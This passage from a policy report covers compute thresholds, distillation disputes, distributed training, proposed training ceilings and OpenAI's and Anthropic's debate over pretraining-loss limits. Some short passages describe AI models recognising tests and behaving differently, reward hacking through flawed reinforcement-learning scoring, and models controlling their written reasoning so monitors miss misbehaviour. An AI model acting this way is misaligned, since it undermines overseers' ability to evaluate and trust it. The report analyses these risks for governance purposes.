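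The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Ruiloba Portilla looked for conditions that would make the method affordable and pointed to two trends, towards smaller models trained on more text and towards cheaper inference. The cost of inference is estimated to fall 73-fold a year, or 27-fold if o1's unusually expensive results are left out. Both trends make long reasoning cheaper to produce in bulk, but they also suit companies with many customers, so neither shows that anyone is repeating the cycle. There is also a limit to how small models can get. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that it is about 30 percent of the most efficient size for a given amount of training compute, and another study found that models below a critical size can't learn rare, complex tasks however much data they see.

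### The dispute over Chinese distillation

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying American models on a large scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that the companies extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through resellers that disguised where the requests came from, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to the scale, the targeting of restricted features and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

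China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's position that distillation is a common and neutral technique, and that American companies have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. However, using a model its owner has published is different from getting around a block on access.

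Distillation lets a company with few chips recover some of what the export limits were meant to deny it, and the limits don't count distillation. In that respect it is design substitution. A company that disguises its requests to the teacher model breaks a contract with the model's owner, but it doesn't make a false declaration about chips.

Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile. They list twelve models that DeepSeek used as teachers for V3 and R1, but most of the twelve did not exist when V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-5, for example, appeared in August 2025. The list may refer to the updated versions that DeepSeek released later, but then it provides little evidence about the original models, whose low cost caused the alarm.

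The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, 10 billion distilled tokens would cost $150,000, adding less than 3 percent to the figure. Those tokens would also make up less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek would have avoided paying to train the teacher models.

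Observers disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that Washington considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks distillation gives reasoning training a very good start but is far from the main driver of progress. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because that would cost too much and add little.

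### What happens when the teacher is unavailable

By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had made distillation harder, which partly tested these claims. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A single anonymous source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, but new limits on renting chips abroad also took effect that month. Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot switched to those models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Losing a teacher model therefore seems to slow these companies without stopping them, and closing one source seems to do little while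 comparable ones stay open.

In September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). This holds for a student model that only imitates its teacher, because it has nothing left to learn once it matches the teacher. But a company can distil first and then improve the student with its own reinforcement learning, so "never" is too strong. Limited compute may hold Chinese companies back more than distillation does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

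Under a trigger threshold, a developer can lawfully train a teacher model, accept the duties that come with it, and use it to produce many capable students that carry no such duties. A ceiling would limit the teacher too. Distillation could then bring the permitted level of ability to smaller models and poorer companies, but students couldn't get far beyond that level by imitation alone. This is the best argument that a ceiling would still work despite distillation, and it would fail only if something like AlphaGo Zero's repeated self-training worked for general models.

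A ceiling is weaker if it binds only some countries. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the American lead if only American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from domestic chips, talent and data and a part that comes from the United States, including through distillation. If American models stopped improving, the second part would soon add little more, but the first would keep growing. China would then take more than seven months to close a seven-month gap, and how much more would depend on how much of its progress comes from the United States.

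Teacher models can also remain usable after rules restrict access to them. A company can close access to a model it runs itself, and it can hide the written reasoning that is most useful for training student models. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google hid Gemini's reasoning, probably for this reason. But a company can't recall weights it has already published, or answers that other developers have already saved.

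## Training runs split across sites, stages or firms, 2023 to 2026

A developer can divide a training run by training one model on clusters in different places, splitting the work into stages that might count separately under a law, or continuing to train a model that another company built. Dividing a run by location doesn't reduce its total compute and may increase it, so it doesn't help a developer escape a rule that adds up all the operations. Dividing a run among companies can matter more, because the law then has to specify which company's total includes the operations.

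Developers have spread runs across sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that these limits are now pushing the biggest clusters beyond single data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues call this *distributed* training because one company coordinates it, and use *decentralised* only for runs in which many participants contribute chips without a central coordinator.

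### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the usual method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes different text and calculates how to adjust the parameters. The groups then average their adjustments before the next step, so all the copies stay identical. Each exchange includes a number for every parameter in the model, and the chips wait until it finishes.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long communication would take when training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over household internet connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second. The model has 671 billion parameters, so at 32 bits each, sending and receiving one update would take about eight days. V3's training took about 235,000 updates, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

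In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs far fewer exchanges between sites. Each site starts from the same copy of the model and trains it separately for many steps. It then sends only the difference between its starting and final parameters. The system averages these differences, uses the result as one large adjustment, and gives every site the updated model. When sites exchange data every 500 steps instead of after every one, they send 500 times less data, and the researchers found only a small loss of quality.

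Covenant AI, a company that organises training over the internet, added heavy compression. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing the adjustments into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sending only the 64 largest in each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each participant saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next round. Participants exchange adjustments only every 30 steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of about 4,400. In the V3 example, that would cut 5,000 years to a little over one.

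Waiting longer between exchanges keeps the chips busier but lets the copies of the model drift apart. In one experiment in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), increasing the interval from 100 steps to 1,000 raised the share of time spent computing from 36 to 85 percent. But the 1.5-billion-parameter model became much worse at predicting text, with its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 18.7 to 28.2.

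Splitting can also save time on very large clusters. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stop all the others. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, let each group of chips continue when another fails. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. Training with eight loosely connected groups spent 88 percent of the cluster's time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could continue with fewer chips.

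### The largest published runs

Covenant-72B was the largest training run over the internet when its developers described it in March 2026. Each participant supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, and at least 70 took part over the run. They alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for 70 seconds.

In the table, compute for the internet runs is calculated with the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. The GPT-4.5 figure is an imprecise estimate from Epoch AI.

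| Run | Where | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet, up to 14 groups of chips | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% |
| Consilience (2025) | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet, up to 20 groups of chips | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% |
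| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Several data centres | Unknown | Unknown | 6.4 × 10^25 | Unknown |

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold and less than a hundredth of the compute estimated for GPT-4.5. Its token counts imply that the participants together performed about 7 × 10^16 operations a second. Epoch AI puts one large Microsoft data centre at about 3 × 10^20, over 4,000 times as many. Companies are still building bigger sites. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models.

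The internet-trained models vary in quality. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Consilience scored 24.2 percent, about the same as guessing. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which used nearly twice as much compute. But Llama 2 dates from 2023. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a centrally trained model in early 2026 should have needed less than a tenth of Llama 2's compute to match it. Covenant-72B was therefore probably trained much less efficiently than the best methods of its time allowed, though this may be due more to its training data than to its slow network links.

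Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs overall. If both rates continued, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network that fast could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU threshold, if its hardware were as fast at training AI as at simulating proteins.

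### Splitting by site and the compute total

Distributed training can waste compute in two ways. Chips may sit idle while they wait for data, which costs money but adds no operations to the total counted by law. The model may also learn less from each operation, which raises that total because the developer needs more operations to reach the same performance. Epoch AI estimates that splitting a run among eight sites with DiLoCo is equivalent to losing a third of its compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase in the number of sites had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run at one site.

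If a company could train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations at one site, it would need 1.2 × 10^25 to train an equally good model across eight sites, which would take it over the EU threshold. Newer methods may require less extra compute. Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss of quality with eight groups for models of up to 9 billion parameters. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) pointed out that researchers rarely tested such models after fine-tuning, but the Google team reports that its method did not harm later post-training either. Even if no extra compute were needed, splitting the run would not reduce the total.

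Rules based on the size of a facility are easier to avoid by splitting a run. The 2023 US executive order also required cloud companies to report large clusters. According to Ansari, this applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second and with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. If a developer had used two distant sites, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations a second, for 60 days at 40 percent of their top speed, neither site would have reached the cluster threshold. The run would still have totalled 2.5 × 10^26 operations, well over the order's separate threshold for models, so the developer would have had to notify the government.

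The sites also don't need a link nearly that fast. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The American rule on remote access to chips, which took effect in November 2026, deals with this better because it adds up linked data centres that share work.

### Dean Ball's argument and the replies

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, autumn 2024) that distributed training would make compute thresholds less useful. He accepted them as a temporary way to identify the few largest developers, but not as a lasting basis for regulation. His main example was a proposal to make data centres check the identity of customers who use enough compute to train a large model. A run divided among several facilities might not reach the limit at any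 of them. Ball was not very worried about leading companies doing this, but thought some other developer might.

This is a good objection to checks on individual facilities but a weaker one to a threshold for the whole model, because the developer owes the same duties wherever its chips are. But governments have no independent way to check the totals developers report, and splitting a run could make it harder for outsiders to notice. Kryś and colleagues raise the same concern, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

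Ball also listed several unknowns, including whether one run could use different types of chips or facilities owned by different companies. Covenant-72B has since been trained on machines from many owners, and Douillard and colleagues have trained a small model on two types of Google chips. Neither result shows that either approach would work for a run as large as GPT-4.5's.

Replies to this concern focus on cost. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre compute to train the most advanced models, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information about customers who rent from more than one of them. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil adds that the internet is too slow and unreliable for the largest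 runs. Distant data centres would need major new fibre-optic connections, which are expensive and easy to track.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is more optimistic about the engineering. It describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. One very large company would still own such a run, which supports Heim and Pilz's point about ownership.

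Their reply is much stronger for the largest models than for all models above a legal threshold. A run of 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, takes about 7 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed. That costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, and about 3,000 chips could finish the run in 100 days. Far more than a dozen companies could afford this, so regulators would have to watch many more companies to find every run above the threshold.

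Transformer acknowledges that reinforcement learning could also weaken the reply, because it needs less communication than pretraining. Separate machines can write attempts at problems using a copy of the model that is a few updates old, and send back only the text. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 groups of machines in this way to continue training QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The resulting model, INTELLECT-2, seems to have performed worse than QwQ-32B, though Kryś and colleagues caution that the decentralised method may not be the reason.

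### A chain of additions

INTELLECT-2 was also split between firms, since one company trained the original model and another continued the training. The EU and New York both add up the compute from all stages when one company does all the work, so pausing between stages doesn't lower that company's total. Such rules are harder to apply when independent companies train a model in turn.

Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 7 × 10^24 operations, and four unrelated companies improve it in turn, each adding 2 × 10^24.

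| Step | Operations added | Running total | Addition compared with the model received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 | |
| First addition | 2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 29% |
| Second addition | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 22% |
| Third addition | 2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 18% |
| Fourth addition | 2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 15% |

If one company did all of this, it would pass the EU threshold with the second addition. If separate companies did it, normally none of them would be responsible for the final model, even though its total is 50 percent above the threshold. The original developer stayed below 10^25, and no later company passed the EU's one-third limit for modifications. New York's law seems to have a similar gap at ten times the scale.

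The Commission could compare the total compute added so far with the compute used for the original model. The second addition would then bring the total to 57 percent, and the company that made it would become responsible. But that company would need to know how much compute the previous one had used, and it would take on the duties because of work it didn't do. Lowering the one-third limit would help less than it seems to, because four additions of 10 percent each to the same model would still bring its total to slightly more than 10^25.

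A small amount of extra training can also change a model a great deal. The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1-Zero would have been below the one-third limit if an unrelated company had done it.

Companies would find it difficult to arrange such a chain just to avoid the law, since hiring contractors doesn't avoid it and unrelated companies would each need their own reason to pay for a stage. But companies already improve published models for ordinary commercial reasons, so a chain could exceed the threshold without anyone planning it. The Commission can still designate the final model if its capabilities are high enough, though it would have to decide which company should carry out the duties.

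Responsibility is clearer for a run like Covenant-72B. At least 70 participants supplied chips, but Covenant AI organised the training and published the model, so a regulator would know whom to ask. A fully decentralised network would have no such organiser. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that no project was fully decentralised yet, though some aimed to be.

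## Proposed ceilings on training compute and pretraining loss, 2025 to 2026

Every compute threshold now in law is a trigger threshold. Developers would have a much stronger reason to design around a ceiling, but ceilings on AI training are still proposals. In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty that would limit training compute. A year later OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree on limits to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

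### The MIRI draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. They want the United States and China to lead the agreement and bring in nearly every other country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

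The treaty has three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval, and inspectors monitor them.
- Post-training runs may not exceed 10^23 operations, a limit that Ruiloba Portilla lists alongside the other two.

The first limit is low enough that it would have made both DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24, illegal. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and they think a limit that is too high could be disastrous. They also expect better methods to make models trained with 10^24 operations more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

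People could keep using existing models, so without the post-training limit, a developer could take a strong one and improve it with reinforcement learning instead of pretraining a new one. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, using about 7 × 10^23 operations, seven times the proposed limit. But the limit would not stop distillation. The extra training for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took only about 5 × 10^21 operations, below all three limits.

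Monitoring training runs of 10^22 operations or more makes it harder to evade the treaty's 10^24 ceiling by splitting a run. If the treaty had only the ceiling, a developer could exceed it in a few stages and describe each one as a separate model. The developer would need more than a hundred stages to also keep each one too small for inspectors to monitor.

The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, six months to perform 10^23 and five years to perform 10^24. A hidden group of the permitted size could therefore exceed the post-training limit in six months, but it would be too slow to threaten the main ceiling.

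Several such groups could also work together. Each participant in the Covenant-72B run supplied at least eight B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s. With seven chips each, they would have been just under the treaty's limit. The run took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, so it would still have needed approval. If the participants had gone ahead without it, inspectors would have had to find dozens of small sites to detect the run. Training without approval would be cheating rather than designing around the limit, but the treaty's success depends on catching it.

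### Objections to the treaty

Better training methods are the most serious problem for a ceiling that may have to last for decades. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, then after five years a model trained with 10^24 operations would match one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into AI algorithms, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions. Compliance would be much harder to verify than for the limit on training, because a researcher can write down a better method in a few pages, while a large training run needs thousands of expensive chips.

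Inference scaling is a smaller problem. Ruiloba Portilla, who examined it with this treaty in mind, found that extra inference can replace some training compute but that the gains level off.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections might expose secrets or help authoritarian governments. They say the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now, but that changes in how developers build AI could make it less effective. They accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

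### Where other proposals put the number

Proposed ceilings on training compute vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^25 operations, and separate proposals by Miotti and Aguirre set the ceiling at 10^27. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier thresholds as low as 10^21, a millionth of the highest ceiling.

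Miotti and Aguirre would also limit processing speed. Under Miotti's limit of 10^19 operations a second, a run of 10^27 operations would take just over three years even at full speed, so the speed limit would restrict developers first. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^20, the same run would take less than four months.

A ceiling of 10^27 operations now looks far too high to restrain much. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, says some of these models advanced the frontier. If the totals include everything that California and New York count, many of the world's strongest models are below those states' thresholds as well. Anthropic has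 been asking since June for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different quantity, how well a system predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) argues that this is the best single measure of progress, because most of a modern AI system's ability comes from training it to predict a very large body of text.

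To calculate pretraining loss, a developer gives the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

Here *N* is the number of tokens. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4 to the correct tokens in a four-token passage, the four terms are 0.11, 0.69, 1.39 and 0.92, and the loss is their average, 0.78. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, since a correct token that the model assigned a probability of 1 percent adds 4.6 to the sum. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

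OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 机器之心 gives those for the later models. The last column converts each loss to the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

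| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

These small differences may matter. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says its models started to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also expects such models to be harder to check for bad behaviour, partly because they will more often recognise that they are being tested.

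He therefore suggests that companies agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not exceed it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The limit would be an industry standard, and he does not say who would judge whether a company had complied.

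Loss has practical advantages as a limit. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't reach a maximum score as ordinary benchmarks do. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four drawbacks that Pachocki concedes. Losses are hard to compare between companies. A given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability. The measure leaves out progress made after pretraining. Loss also has an unknown minimum, because no model can predict text perfectly.

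### What loss counts that compute does not

Suppose a developer finds a method that makes every training operation twice as useful. With 10^25 operations it can now train a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10^25. A compute ceiling treats this model the same as one trained with 10^25 operations by the old method, but the new model has a lower loss, so it is closer to a loss limit. A loss limit therefore avoids the main fault of a fixed limit on compute or on fishing days, because it doesn't weaken as pretraining methods improve.

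Anthropic and OpenAI agree on this point. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had become the main source of new capability, so loss is now a much more informative measure of a model than its training compute. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run.

OpenAI's loss figures also suggest that progress sped up sharply in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take OpenAI almost a year and a half at the old rate and two and a half months at the new one.

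It is less clear how much of this came from better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years' worth of research and spare computing capacity at once. A compute limit would have counted part of that change.

Anthropic's figures partly support this explanation. The company measures loss on a different scale, so only the change in pace is comparable. According to 机器之心, its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, released that autumn, a pace of at most about 0.03 a year. An unreleased November model reached 0.225, which would raise the pace since April to about 0.043 a year, but this comparison excludes it because METR also excluded OpenAI's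 unreleased model. Among released models, Anthropic's pace increased far less than OpenAI's sevenfold, so a good part of OpenAI's acceleration was probably catching up.

The measurements may also be flawed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. It also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. The blogger doubts that, but points out that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

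Improvement in OpenAI's scores on broad capability tests did not speed up to the same degree. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, published on 5 December, that the difference arises because models vary in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Whatever the reason, a given drop in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in ability, which makes it hard to know where to set a limit.

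### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. These figures come from 机器之心's report on his post, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives the same index scores for the OpenAI models.

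| Model | Loss (each company's own scale) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Like the London Treaty's limit on gun calibre, it would restrict one way of increasing power but not another.

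This is a good argument against using loss alone, but the examples come from the period when companies were just starting to train models to reason. GPT-4.5 did not have that training and would probably have beaten o3 with it, so it made some sense for a limit on what models could become to stop it. Loss has also been a better guide recently. Across seven of Anthropic's 2026 models, all trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, the index rises from 169.9 to 186.3 as loss falls from 0.250 (Fable 5) to 0.225 (the unreleased November model), with only one model out of order. That close relationship might not survive a limit on loss, though, because developers would then have a reason to raise the index without lowering the loss.

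Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no sacrifice. Near the end of pretraining, developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which lowers its loss. A company could change this schedule, add a second training goal, switch to a method that doesn't predict one token at a time, or let the format of its training text drift away from that of the test text. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that such changes need not weaken the finished model after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the company would give up nothing they value.

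A company would find it harder to lower its score on a capability index. It would have to sell a worse product or hide what its model can do, and auditors have a better chance of discovering a lie. In this report's terms, companies could get around a loss limit through design substitution, but to get around a capability limit they would mostly have to resort to false declaration.

The third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models, and might even move ordinary text prediction into that stage. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a high score, so if the scoring is flawed, heavy training teaches the model to exploit the flaw. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

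Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was in a test, so it may have behaved well because it was being tested. The audit compares models of different strength, not different amounts of reinforcement learning, so it suggests that strong pretraining helps but doesn't test the effect of reinforcement learning, which is the other half of Kaplan's argument.

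OpenAI has reason to fear stronger pretraining instead, because as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and people who read the reasoning will miss more. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve as well, and thinks limiting only pretraining is riskier. Neither company has published conclusive evidence of which danger is larger.

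OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing models, and each would gain from a rule that slowed the other first. OpenAI's proposed measure leaves out post-training. Anthropic's reply relies on an index and an audit that Anthropic runs itself, and Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings but OpenAI's models at their public ones. The difference in settings doesn't affect the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5, since both are OpenAI's models. Both companies did give up some advantage by publishing figures that help their competitors.

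### Tokenizers and comparability

An industry-wide loss limit needs a common unit, and tokens differ between developers. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their loss per token, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to any limit.

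Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,040 each. One model splits the text into 1,300 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.80. The other splits it into 1,700, so its loss per token is 0.61. A rule against loss per token below 0.70 would stop the second model and allow the first, though they are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives both models the same score.

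OpenAI staff quickly replied that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. They seem to be right about the arithmetic, but Manheim's complaint was that a company seeking a fair rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

The companies would also have to use the same test text, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily prepare it. Developers usually have a reason to train on a shared test, since doing so improves their score. Under a loss limit they would want a worse score, so they might leave material similar to the test out of their training data. A company tested on computer code, for example, could postpone most of its training on code until after the measurement.

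### Overhang

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agree that companies could game a loss limit. Their extreme example is a model that can never produce the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the formula takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives that letter, which is zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have more trouble with a new tokenizer or training goal, which a company could have adopted for honest reasons. Auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to see whether its loss fell suspiciously fast.

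They worry more about *overhang*, unused capacity for progress that builds up under a limit. Companies would still have a reason to look for better training methods while the limit held, and they could use all of them at once if it ended or they broke it. Someone could also steal the methods and use them sooner.

Suppose a limit lasts a year, and research continues at half its previous speed. When the limit ends, companies have six months of progress ready to use. If they can apply it in a few weeks, they end up about six months behind their old schedule instead of a year. They also go through six months of progress in those few weeks, which leaves little time to test each step.

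Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They argue that overhang makes a limit harmful only if the damage from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Governments or companies might also lift the limit gradually, or keep it. They expect auditors to catch the worst gaming and companies to improve the standard over time. They accept that reinforcement learning alone might produce an AI better than any human researcher, but they think this makes the limit incomplete rather than harmful. Further limits could also be added to a first agreement.

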